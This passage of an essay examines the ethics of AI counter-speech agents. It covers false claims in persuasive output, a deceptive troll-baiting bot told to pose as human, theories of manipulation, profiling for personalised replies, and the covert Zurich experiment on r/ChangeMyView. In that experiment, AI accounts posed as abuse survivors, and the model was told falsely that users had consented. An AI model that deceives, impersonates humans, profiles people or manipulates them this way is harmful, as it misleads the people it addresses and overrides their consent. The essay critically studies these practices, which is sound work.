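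The remedy is to penalize false claims during training. If the operator subtracts *c* points for each one, a claim with probability *q* of being true is worth 0.3 − *c*(1 − *q*) on average, so it is worth making only when *q* is above 1 − 0.3/*c*. A penalty of 0.6 points sets this threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 3 points raises it to 90%. But someone or something has to catch the false claims. If the checker misses half, the 3-point penalty is equivalent to a 1.5-point penalty, and the threshold falls to 80%.

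An operator might lose little persuasive power by leaving out inaccurate claims. The most persuasive combinations moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points. If each claim contributes 0.30 points, removing the 6.6 inaccurate ones would reduce that by about 2 points. This is only a rough guide, because the 0.30 figure describes a pattern across strategies and doesn't come from adding or removing single claims.

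A counter-speech agent usually posts a short reply with room for a claim or two, so each reply can contain few doubtful facts, but errors accumulate across replies. If 81% of its claims are accurate, a thousand replies with one claim each would contain about 190 inaccurate claims. If errors are independent, a reply with three claims would have only a 53% chance of being fully accurate.

### Current chatbots and propaganda

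The models in those experiments are now old, and current ones do better on at least some tests. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, published a test of six chatbots and four search engines on 30 questions based on foreign propaganda. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed Kyiv's Pechersk Lavra monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot caught that falsehood. Across all the questions, the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false story.

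Loaded questions resemble hostile posts because both rest on false assumptions. Search engines handle loaded questions poorly, which is a concern for agents like FIRE, which search the web before they reply. If the search query repeats the post's premise, the results may support it.

But the chatbots in this test were answering questions, without instructions to win an argument. In the 2025 experiments, the share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions changed. An operator therefore needs to measure a model's errors under the operator's own instructions and can't rely on the model's score as a neutral assistant.

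### Lying to harassers

Most of the operators described so far wanted the people they answered to stop, but Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who helped halt the WannaCry cyberattack in 2017, built a bot to keep them arguing. According to Tech Times UK's *WannaCry Hero Builds AI Bot to Trap Internet Trolls in Endless Arguments* (2026), when someone left a mean comment under one of his posts, Hutchins looked through the account's history. If the person seemed to be a serial harasser, he added them to a watchlist, and the software passed their later replies to a language model running locally.

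In his prompt, Hutchins tells the model that it is a "calm, confident human being" and should be "as annoying as possible while still keeping them engaged". In a three-day trial, one user reportedly spent about 20 minutes a day arguing with it. When Hutchins revealed the bot in October 2026, people on TikTok and Threads asked him to release the code.

His defence is that ignoring or blocking trolls sends them off to find someone who is more easily hurt. A troll who spends twenty minutes on a bot isn't spending that time on a frightened teenager. His supporters could add the old argument that harassers have given up any right to complain. In 1797, the French writer Benjamin Constant held that people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, and that a murderer asking where his victim is hiding has no such right. Immanuel Kant replied that the duty to be truthful holds even then,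 and few people have agreed with him.

The lie to the murderer protects a known person from immediate danger, whereas nobody knows whom Hutchins's bot protects, or whether it protects anyone. He expects calm replies to annoy trolls more and make them try harder, and an angrier troll could be more abusive to everyone else that evening. A three-day trial with no control group can't show whether the bot protects people or exposes them to more abuse.

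Forfeiture also applies only to the harasser. Other people who read the thread have done nothing to lose their claim to the truth, and they may believe a statistic that the model invents to irritate the harasser.

The philosopher Sissela Bok proposed a more demanding test in her book *Lying* (1978). Anyone considering a deception should first look for an honest alternative, then ask whether they could defend the deception to a public of reasonable people, including the people deceived. Hutchins did make his deception public, and the response was enthusiastic. But approval from people who are sick of trolls isn't enough for Bok's test, because her public also includes anyone who might end up on a watchlist.

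An exception for lying to harassers would also have the same flaw as one for good causes, because harassers often describe their victims as the real harassers and could run the same bot against them. Drivers tolerate unmarked police cars because the law limits who may use them and courts can correct mistakes. People on a private watchlist have no such protection, however carefully Hutchins compiles his.

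The bot may also fail Bok's first step. One troll argued with it, without realising it was a bot, on the same thread in which Hutchins revealed it. Hutchins stopped the automated replies and told the user that it was just a bot, but the user carried on anyway. A single case proves little, but if some harassers will argue with what they know is a machine, the lie is unnecessary. Hutchins could test this by labelling the bot for half the people on his list.

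Practical jokes are a weaker precedent than they seem. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that his strict personal code on lying allows jokes only if they are harmless and the truth comes out within a few minutes. A deception that takes up part of someone's day for three days is well outside that exception.

The bot is hard to classify as counter-speech. It may well oppose what the harasser wrote, but its purpose is to get another reply. Hutchins would count another hundred furious comments as a success, while in most of the field trials they would have counted as a failure.

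Two older Twitter bots, both described in Engadget's *Sarah Nyberg's Twitter bot feeds the emptiness of alt-right trolls* (2016), illustrate the difference. Nigel Leck's 2010 bot found people who denied global warming and replied with explanations of the science. That was counter-speech, though no one had asked for it. Nyberg's bot didn't automatically tweet at anyone, but it argued with those who took the bait, to "expose reactionaries and harassers".

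Hutchins's bot is closer to Nyberg's, and "decoy" describes it better than "counter-speech" does. The argument for answering bad speech with more speech assumes that the answer is meant to be heard, so a decoy needs a justification more like self-defence. That justification depends on whether the decoy protects anyone and whether something gentler would be enough.

### What developers require

Operators who use a hosted model from OpenAI or Anthropic also have to take the developer's rules into account. OpenAI announced on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that it had reorganised its rules around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

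Under OpenAI's rewritten rulebook, a model may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Developers and users can change most of the rules, which are defaults. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the rulebook.

Under an earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), if a user asks whether the model's instructions forbid the word "delve", and they do, the model should decline to answer rather than falsely say no. It may depart from the truth only as a last resort, to protect information that its instructions explicitly mark as confidential. It also may not quietly follow instructions in a way that misleads the user, unless those instructions are marked confidential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the October 2026 version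 similar in philosophy and practice to its predecessor. If these exceptions survive, an operator might use them to hide an agent's aim from the people it argues with.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should never create a false impression, even through "technically true statements" or "selective emphasis". It may still write a persuasive essay that doesn't reflect its own views, because Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both parties know don't directly express the speaker's views.

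In counter-speech, the operator knows it asked for a reply that argues one side, but the man who posted about Mill Lane doesn't know that. He reads the reply as a plain statement about housing, so the exception for performative assertions shouldn't apply. OpenAI's permission to take a side "when asked" raises a similar question, since only the operator asked.

Disclosing the aim would help here. If the reply began "Automated message from the campaign for the new flats", the man would know he was reading an advocate's case and could allow for what it left out. Disclosure would not excuse false statements, because people expect advocates to choose their facts but not to invent them.

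Who posts the reply may also affect which of Anthropic's rules apply. The constitution's honesty principles cover only Claude's own assertions, while its separate principles on avoiding harm govern whether Claude may help someone else mislead people. A reply that a campaigner edits and posts under their own name is the campaigner's assertion, but one that the agent posts directly looks much more like Claude's own, even though readers could see the same misleading sentence in both cases.

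The constitution lets operators give Claude a different name and personality, but not have it claim to be human when someone sincerely and directly asks. Hutchins's prompt is hard to reconcile with that rule. But he was running a model locally, where a developer has no practical way to enforce such rules. An operator who did the same would lose little persuasive power. In the 2025 experiments, having a second model choose among drafts raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

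## Persuasion and manipulation

Suppose the campaign for the new flats runs an agent that discloses everything and says nothing false. It replies to the man who posted about Mill Lane: "Automated message from the campaign for the new flats. We'd like you to delete this post. We have read two years of your comments and think your mother is on the waiting list. Would she be proud of what you wrote?"

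Most people would still call this manipulative. The message uses the man's feelings about his mother to get him to delete what he wrote, and gives him no reason to think he was wrong about the flats. But some philosophers would disagree, so an operator that promises not to manipulate anyone needs to know what counts as manipulation.

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can weigh, and with coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about what makes other kinds of influence manipulative.

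### Three accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. In one example, a person loves martinis but ought not to drink. If friends openly put martinis in front of her, she knows what they are doing and can resist, so they haven't manipulated her even if she gives in. If other friends secretly agree to share articles about alcohol and weight gain where she will see them, they have manipulated her, even though the articles may be accurate and she ends up doing what she thinks best.

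An influence can be open even if people can't explain the psychology behind it. The photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet is open because smokers understand roughly why it is there. It would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to put it there so that people would drink instead of smoking. The influence of the developer who secretly paid for Mill Lane Facts was hidden in the same way.

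On this account, manipulators typically exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions, and the concern grows the better they know a person's weaknesses. The law review article treats hiddenness as the only strictly necessary condition for manipulation, but *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), by the same three philosophers, includes exploitation in the definition.

The main counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden are tactics used openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure among the things people ordinarily call manipulation, yet a teenager who nags for a phone hides nothing. Susser and colleagues deny that open guilt trips are manipulation. On their account, anyone who gives in to one has either met irresistible pressure, which is coercion, or acted on a bad reason. They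 would therefore have to say that the message about the man's mother is not manipulative, which is hard to accept just to keep a definition simple.

On a second account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Read strictly, this covers subliminal advertising (if it worked as people imagine) and hypnosis, but hardly anything in a comment thread. A looser reading includes every influence that isn't a rational argument, which is far too broad. Asking someone to imagine being insulted appeals to feeling, as does wearing a suit to an interview, and few people would call either manipulative. Defenders of this account can reply that suitable emotions are part of reasoning well, but then they have to say which emotions are suitable.

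Robert Noggle tried to do that in an account first published in 1996. He argued that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should fit the situation. This explains why the message about the mother is wrong, since what she would think is irrelevant to who gets the flats. It might also explain when a similar message would be acceptable, because some guilt is fitting if the post was cruel.

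But nagging is a problem for this account too, because someone who gives in to a nagging child may have no false belief or misplaced emotion and simply want some peace. Noggle's newer theory, which he defends in a 2025 book and in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026), therefore counts acting against one's better judgement as another kind of mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Noggle also wrote, it remains to be seen whether other philosophers will accept that pressure works this way.

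### Five replies

The accounts are easier to compare on particular cases. Here are five replies to the man who posted about Mill Lane, all invented, from an agent that says openly that it is automated and who runs it:

- An empathy appeal: "The families on Mill Lane can read this. Imagine your own street talking about you that way."
- A shaming reply: "You should be ashamed of yourself. What kind of person writes this?"
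- A reminder of community norms: "People in this group argue about housing all the time. Hardly anyone calls a neighbour a parasite."
- A reply fitted to inferred loneliness: "The residents' association meets on Thursday and there's always someone to talk to. Most of them have got to know the new families." The agent chose this because the man posts after midnight and no longer mentions his wife.
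- A tenth reply in one evening: "You still haven't answered the point about the letting figures." The man stopped responding after the second.

| Reply | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason, loosely understood | Falling short of ideals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | No | Yes | Only if it exaggerates the hurt |
| Shaming | No | Yes | Only if the shame is undeserved or excessive |
| Norms | Only if its purpose is hidden | Partly | Only if the norm is invented or irrelevant |
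| Loneliness | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is meant to change his view of refugees |
| Tenth reply | No | Yes | Not in 1996; in the newer theory, if he gives in against his own judgement |

All five replies would probably pass under the strict version of the second account, although the loneliness reply might fail if it appealed to a motive the man wasn't aware of.

The three accounts come closest to agreeing about loneliness. The man can see the invitation, but he can't see that software picked it because he seemed to have nobody to talk to. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case from 2017, when an Australian newspaper reported that a leaked Facebook document described how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook denied that its tools worked that way, but Susser and colleagues think the practice described would be manipulative "beyond any doubt".

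The invitation might still do the man good, since he may enjoy the meeting and think better of refugees once he has met some. Noggle's ideals would allow an invitation that offered him company because he needed it, but not one designed to make him adopt the group's opinions for fear of losing its company. Both invitations could use the same words, so a reader of the thread couldn't tell them apart.

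Whether reminding someone of a group's norms is manipulative depends on context. Minnesota once told its residents that 90% of them paid their taxes, to encourage the rest to pay. Susser and colleagues call this plausibly manipulative even though it was true, because its purpose may have been hidden. When a reminder appears under a post that calls people parasites, its purpose is clear. It also gives the poster some relevant information, since what a group accepts matters to anyone who wants to keep taking part in it.

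Accounts of manipulation differ most clearly on shaming, and automation makes the disagreement more important. Under Noggle's 1996 account, whether an emotion is appropriate depends on the influencer's own standards. An operator that sincerely believed everyone its detector flagged deserved shame would not be manipulating them by shaming them, even if more than half the flags were wrong, as in the earlier worked example. Other philosophers use an objective standard, under which shaming the wrongly flagged commenters would be manipulative even if the operator was sincere.

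Intention raises a similar difficulty. Susser and colleagues count a hidden influence as manipulation only if someone means it to be hidden. But a model trained to get posts deleted might learn to mention people's mothers or their loneliness without anyone having chosen that tactic. Michael Klenk's account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fits such cases better. He holds that manipulators are negligent because they don't care whether their method shows people any reason to do what the manipulator wants. An operator that rewards deletions and never looks at how the model gets them would meet that description. Evans and colleagues proposed a similar standard of negligence for false statements.

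The hidden-influence account is stricter than Noggle's in cases like the shared articles about alcohol. Operators of counter-speech agents usually believe that they are bringing people closer to the truth. If they are right, a covert campaign that leaves people with more accurate beliefs and fitting emotions could pass Noggle's 1996 test, but it would still count as manipulation under the hidden-influence account because it is covert.

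An operator can judge replies without a settled definition of manipulation. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying what troubles people about an influence and asking whether it is a problem. For the five replies, the troubling features are concealment, undeserved shame, the use of a private weakness and sheer persistence. Any of these is a reason to rewrite a reply or not send it.

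Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences, and most would let an interrogator manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But on the common view that there is always some moral reason against manipulation, the interrogator should still prefer a method that doesn't manipulate, if one would work. A counter-speech operator nearly always has such a method, which is to just state the relevant facts.

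Operators could object that every reply has some tone and emotional effect, so they may as well choose the tone that works best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of "nudges" with the example of a man on a crowded underground train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a job rival out of the door as it closes.

### Methods that favour the truth

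All these accounts judge one influence on one person. In 2017 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander proposed a test that considers what happens when everyone uses the same method. His Slate Star Codex essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* calls a method of winning arguments symmetric if it works equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong. It counts violence, rhetoric and moving documentaries as symmetric, since a tobacco company can hire as good a film-maker as the health authorities can. Logical debate is asymmetric, at least in ideal conditions, because the side that is right can present stronger evidence.

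Suppose a moving story persuades ten readers in a hundred of a claim, whether the claim is true or false, while a carefully sourced reply persuades six if the claim is true and two if it is false. An operator with no opponents would persuade more readers with the story. But if both sides tell stories, the effects cancel out, while if both sides write sourced replies, the side with the true claim gains a net four readers in a hundred. Testing whether a method works better for true claims than for false ones therefore matters most where several operators run agents against one another.

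Alexander argues that a side relying on symmetric methods, which work equally well for true and false claims, wins only by luck, when it happens to have the better speakers. He doesn't ask anyone to give them up entirely, since the other side will use them. For counter-speech, the test is best read as a preference, other things being equal, for methods that would fail if the claim were false. An outsider could audit an agent for this by having it argue the opposite case and comparing the results.

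Appeals to empathy do badly on the test. The Mill Lane families deserve sympathy, but a campaign against them could write, "Imagine waiting ten years and watching strangers get your keys." That might be just as moving, and it would support a false claim about who gets the flats. Still, an appeal to empathy can include a claim that is true or false, such as that the post hurts the families, and readers can ask the families about it. The more an appeal depends on what real people have said, the harder it is to copy for a false cause.

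Evidence favours the truth more than empathy does, but less than people tend to assume. Alexander himself mentions tobacco companies that paid for accurate research into other causes of disease to draw attention away from smoking. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that evidence can also persuade through quantity, whether or not it is accurate. Evidence favours the truth only when somebody can check it and has a reason to. A reply with one figure and a link to the council's website passes the test better than one with eight figures and no source, even if the second persuades more people.

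Few arguments on social media meet Alexander's conditions, which are that both people have chosen to talk, respect each other, stick to the subject and have no audience cheering them on. A public reply to a stranger fails the first condition and usually the last. Short replies can also favour the wrong side. "Refugees get the flats" takes four words, while explaining that four families got four of the 212 flats, but that those four were among the six largest, takes a paragraph. In a later essay, *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), Alexander considers whether the asymmetry of reason can favour the wrong side.

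The test also can't serve as a definition of manipulation. Correct spelling, a friendly greeting and translation into the reader's own language help true and false claims about equally, yet they do no harm. Conversely, an agent could read a man's private messages to find out which doubts he had, then answer each with sound evidence. This might well work better for true claims than for false ones, but it would still be outrageous.

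The test is also hard to apply to messages that make no factual claim. People could agree about every letting figure and still disagree about a demand such as "Don't call your neighbours parasites". An operator can ask whether the reasons behind the demand would hold up in discussion, but no fact-checker can score them.

### Fitting a reply to its reader

The July 2026 study *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* examined personalised replies. The researchers collected 128 toxic comments from five political communities on Reddit, 85 of them from r/politics. They kept only comments by people who had posted at least 20 times, because fewer posts gave them too little to build a profile from.

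The researchers gave Llama 2 information about these users in two forms. One version of the prompt included ten of the user's earlier comments, with the instruction to use them "to understand the user's style and personalize your response". The other included a summary of only the writing style and interests shown in twenty comments. The researchers told the model that wrote the summaries not to infer age, gender or other personal details. In both versions, the earlier comments came from anywhere on Reddit, so something a user had written in a community about divorce or illness could shape a reply in a political argument.

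The 36 configurations produced 4,608 replies. Crowd workers rated seven of the configurations, based on 20 typical replies that the researchers took from each. One group of 2,444 people saw only the toxic comment and the reply. Another group of 2,353 also saw the community's name, the previous message and a summary of the user.

In the first group, replies written with both the preceding conversation and the user's ten comments scored higher than generic ones on both suitability as counter-speech and persuasiveness. In the second group, the significant gain in persuading the person who wrote the toxic comment came from replies written with the conversation but without the user's comment history. Raters did find the replies that used the history much more personal.

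These results only weakly support reading people's old posts. Crowd workers rated no configuration that gave the untrained model the history without the conversation, so the study can't isolate what the history added. Replies that used both the history and the conversation were also longer, averaging 74 tokens (words or parts of words) versus 56 for the generic ones. Individual raters agreed barely more than chance, averaging 0.004 on a measure similar to Cohen's kappa. With thousands of raters, a study can still detect a small average difference, but that difference is a poor guide to how any one reader would react.

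The researchers' analysis suggests that raters mostly rewarded replies that sounded like a moderator's. Raters preferred replies from the model without extra training to those from the specially trained versions, though they also thought them more obviously machine-written. About 90% of the replies they preferred contained a stock moderation phrase. About 91% of replies from the trained version that used both the conversation and the history contained no request, appeal to a norm or other sign of moderation, and nearly 9% were toxic.

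The study's safeguard, an instruction not to infer personal details, was also missing from the version that did well. It appeared only in the prompt for writing summaries, and the researchers never showed raters any replies based on those summaries. The successful version received ten raw comments, from which a model may pick up on a bereavement or a drinking problem even if no one intends it to. The researchers say they aimed only to capture topics and style. They recommend that anyone who deploys such a system limit profiling, disclose the use of AI and let people opt out.

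Defenders of personalisation can say that adapting an argument to the listener is ordinary courtesy. A good doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a nurse and to a frightened child. A neighbour who knew that the man's mother was on the waiting list would probably mention it gently before correcting his figures, and it would be strange to accuse her of profiling him. A generic reply can even insult him by treating him as a type.

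But the neighbour knows about his mother because he or his mother told her, or because she lives nearby. He knows roughly what the neighbour knows, and a good deal about her too. An agent that has searched two years of his comments can use things he has forgotten writing, in places where he expected a different audience, while he knows nothing about the agent. Each comment may have been public, but he never published the profile that the agent can build by collecting them.

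How the operator uses the information also matters. If the man writes that his mother needs a ground-floor flat, an agent can give him the figures for ground-floor flats, which makes the evidence more relevant to his question. In the message at the start of this section, the same kind of detail only makes the guilt stronger.

An operator can test a reply by asking whether it could say in the reply, without embarrassment, what it knows about the reader and why it used that information. "You said above that your mum has been waiting six years, so here are the figures for older applicants" passes. "We wrote to you tonight because you seem lonely since your wife left" would make most people want to close their account. If a reply works only as long as the reader doesn't know why he received it, Susser and colleagues would call it manipulation, and on this point they seem right.

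Disclosure doesn't solve every problem, as the message about the mother shows. A safer rule is to use only what the person has said in the same thread. An operator would lose little persuasive power by following it, judging by the small effect of personalisation in the 2025 experiments. The covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView also compared personalised and generic replies, on people who had never agreed to take part.

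One good reason to read a user's earlier posts is that they may show that a seemingly hateful comment was a joke between friends, or that its author is in crisis and a public rebuke would be cruel. An operator could let its software read these posts to decide whether to reply, but withhold them from the model that writes the replies. This would still be a kind of surveillance, but the model couldn't use the posts to exploit the user's vulnerabilities.

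### The tenth reply

Persisting in an argument takes a person time. Schmidt and Koch's participants took two and a half minutes to write a reply unaided, so ten replies would take 25 minutes, and most people would give up well before then. An agent could write ten replies for 50 US cents, based on the Polish trial's cost of five cents each. It can also answer within seconds at any hour, and start again whenever the other person next posts.

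Someone who gets ten messages from a neighbour can at least infer that she cares a great deal, whereas ten replies from an automated agent show only that nobody set a limit. People usually end an argument with someone who won't drop it by wearing them out, embarrassing them or waiting for them to go to bed, and none of these works on an agent.

An operator that measures success by deletions may find that nagging works. If each reply has an independent 3% chance of making a user delete a post, ten replies have a 26% chance. The deletion count would be the same whether the user had changed his mind or only wanted the notifications to stop. Nagging would also work just as well on someone who had posted the truth.

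If each of the ten replies instead contains a new and sound argument, the operator could avoid manipulating anyone and still treat people badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for himself and has made clear that he doesn't want them. It concludes that this is excessive but doesn't seem to be manipulation. The philosopher Marcia Baron says that manipulative people misjudge whom they should try to influence, when and how much, and such an operator would make the same mistake.

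Long arguments aren't bad in themselves. Alexander compares useful debate to psychotherapy, where a patient may need months to question a belief, and says he has never changed his own mind in a single moment. But a patient chooses to come back each week. If the man on Mill Lane answers the agent nine times, its tenth reply is part of a conversation, and he may even welcome its availability at three in the morning. If he stopped answering after the second reply, the agent is pursuing him by sending eight more. An agent can respect this difference by replying once uninvited, then only when he answers.

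Limiting each agent's replies doesn't protect a user from many agents together. If ten operators each allow one reply, the user still gets ten in an evening, although no single operator has nagged him. People who pile on to a post have some chance of noticing the crowd and deciding that he has had enough. To do the same, agents would have to count the replies already in the thread, including those from other operators, and stay out once somebody had made the point.

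## Consent of users and communities

An agent that replies once and then waits has still started the conversation without asking. The man who posted about Mill Lane wrote in a group where any member can comment, so he has little reason to object to getting a reply. It is much less clear whether he agreed to hear from software, to take part in a study of its effects, or to let it search two years of his comments.

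### What posting in public implies

People who post where comments are open know that others may answer, and ordinary replies usually rest on no more consent than that. Consent to automated replies depends more on where they appear. A labelled bot would surprise few users on X, where people routinely question the platform's own chatbot, but members of a town's Facebook group expect to hear from neighbours. Even where bots are common, users who expect automated replies haven't necessarily agreed to them, just as people expect spam without agreeing to receive it.

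Being studied raises a separate question of consent. In 2024 a UK-based team published a paper on how people experience a diagnosis of schizophrenia, using anonymised posts from the Reddit community r/schizophrenia. According to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*, the community had a clear rule that moderators must approve all research, and the team never contacted them. After complaints, the team retracted the paper. The moderators then polled their users, who chose to keep the rule. They also added a tag for anyone who wanted to opt out of data collection, but nobody used it. Perhaps few people minded, or perhaps they trusted the moderators to refuse bad projects. Since either could explain the unused tag, an operator can't assume that people who don't opt out have consented.

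Consent to profiling is the hardest kind of consent to infer from a public post, because the person who wrote it never published the profile that software could build from their comments.

People can also agree in advance to have some information withheld. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with debaters and canvassers, they obtained informed consent from every participant but didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or a machine.

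### Terms of service

Some counter-speech experimenters have relied on the platforms' terms of service to establish consent. They argue that users accept terms under which strangers can read and answer their posts, so they have already consented to an experiment that consists of doing so.

A platform's terms of service support the modest point that a public post is open to replies, but they are weak evidence of what users want. Few people read them, and nobody can use the site without accepting them. If a platform changed its terms to allow every kind of bot, its users would count as having consented even if none of them had changed their minds.

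An operator that cites a site's terms of service as evidence of users' consent also has to follow the rest of those terms. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the best-known experiment of this kind violated the site's user agreement and rules, as well as the rules of the community where it took place (404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

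### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

That community was r/ChangeMyView, where nearly four million members can post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. A poster who finds a comment convincing awards it a "delta". If posting ever implies consent to persuasion, it does here, but the rules forbid undisclosed bots and AI-generated comments. Members had therefore asked for arguments on the understanding that people would make them.

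In April 2024, a researcher at the University of Zurich presented four planned studies to a faculty ethics committee, including one that would use chatbots in online forums. A university spokeswoman later said the project aimed to investigate whether AI could "reduce polarization in value-based political discourse", according to Ho in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. The committee warned that the forum study would be "exceptionally" challenging. It advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the team went ahead without telling users or moderators.

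The team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a system that ran between November 2024 and March 2025. Software picked posts that could be answered without knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies, an AI judge picked one through a knockout tournament, and one of the team's accounts posted it after at least ten minutes. In the personalised condition, another model first estimated the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.

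| Condition | What the model worked from | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post and the guessed profile | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, after training on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Some of the AI-run accounts posed as people with specific identities and experiences, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*). 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces one comment that began, "I'm a male survivor of (willing to call it) statutory rape." The researchers said they had checked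 every comment by hand to make sure it wasn't harmful, so a person had approved that one. They had also told the language model that the users had consented. Matt Hodgkinson of the Directory of Open Access Journals found it ironic that they needed to lie to the model, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*.

### Why the human comparison is weak

The main result was that AI persuaded people three to six times as often as human commenters did. The comparison has serious problems, even though the researchers counted generously for the humans, crediting each human comment with any delta awarded in the discussion beneath it, and the result held after they accounted for how quickly the AI replied.

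The team commented on 1,061 posts in the period it analysed but discarded every post that later disappeared, leaving 478. If unpersuaded posters were more likely to delete their posts, or to have moderators remove them, this exclusion would inflate the AI's success rate. The abstract mentions no such exclusion for the human comments. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas for the whole experiment, a rate of 7.7%. That is still nearly three times the human rate, but less than half the rate reported for the generic and personalised conditions.

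The AI submitted the best of 16 drafts on posts chosen to suit it, while the human baseline included hastily written comments. The comparison is a fair test of what an operator could achieve with such a system, but it doesn't reliably show whether AI argues better than a person who is trying hard.

The identities and experiences invented for the AI accounts are a bigger problem. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators later released with Reddit's permission. The model classified 43% as claiming an identity and 65% as appealing to personal experience. Honest people can't invent a trauma to suit the thread, and nobody knows how many of the deltas depended on an invented one. A delta marks a changed view, but it is also a public courtesy to someone who made a good point, and the team did not later measure what the posters believed.

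Profiling had no detectable benefit. Personalised comments did 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones, with almost completely overlapping confidence intervals. With roughly 160 posts in each condition, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but the larger 2025 experiments on political persuasion also found that personalisation added little.

### What happened afterwards

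The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it was over, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. The moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They objected to the impersonation and to AI that targeted posters "in personal ways that they did not sign up for", as 9to5Mac quotes them. They also asked the university to block publication, arguing that it would encourage other researchers to run similar experiments.

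The moderators did not oppose research in general. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum without experimenting on anyone. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the Zurich team was "actively manipulating members of the subreddit rather than simply observing data".

Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and prepared formal legal demands. The university formally warned the principal investigator but at first defended publication, saying the project had yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. Within days it announced that the researchers had decided not to publish. It also said its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

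The researchers first apologised for breaking the rules but insisted that the study's importance justified doing so. They later offered a "full and deeply felt apology". Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that responsibility remained unclear because the university said the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the apparent profiling but had not opened a formal investigation, which would first have required deciding whether to investigate the university or individuals.

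### Whether the secrecy was necessary

The researchers' best argument was that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them. Malicious operators won't ask permission, so a study done with consent can't show what those operators could achieve. The team also called its effect on the forum negligible, since its accounts posted 10 to 15 comments a day among about 7,000.

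Ethics committees sometimes waive consent. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions for a waiver under US federal rules. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, must not harm participants' rights and welfare, and must be impractical to carry out without the waiver. Where appropriate, the researchers must also inform participants afterwards. These rules did not bind a Swiss team, but they are a useful test.

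In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says that a low-risk study involves only the risks of daily life. She thinks the Reddit experiment probably wasn't low-risk because it involved posing as a trauma therapist, and people don't share traumatic events in their everyday lives. She also says that researchers who work without consent must explain themselves as soon as possible and let people withdraw their data.

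The experiment also has trouble meeting the impracticability condition for waiving consent. Telling each user beforehand would have spoiled the result, but the team could have asked the moderators privately. The obstacle was their likely refusal, which can't count as a reason for not asking.

A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report suggested another approach, borrowed from Sissela Bok, whose test for lies came up earlier. A government can't ask citizens to approve a secret war plan, but it can ask whether they accept secret war plans in general. Researchers could likewise ask a community whether it would allow undisclosed AI comments at some point in the coming year, within stated limits. Members would be a little more suspicious than usual, though probably much less than volunteers in a laboratory. Many communities would refuse, and the researchers would have to go elsewhere.

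### Asking first

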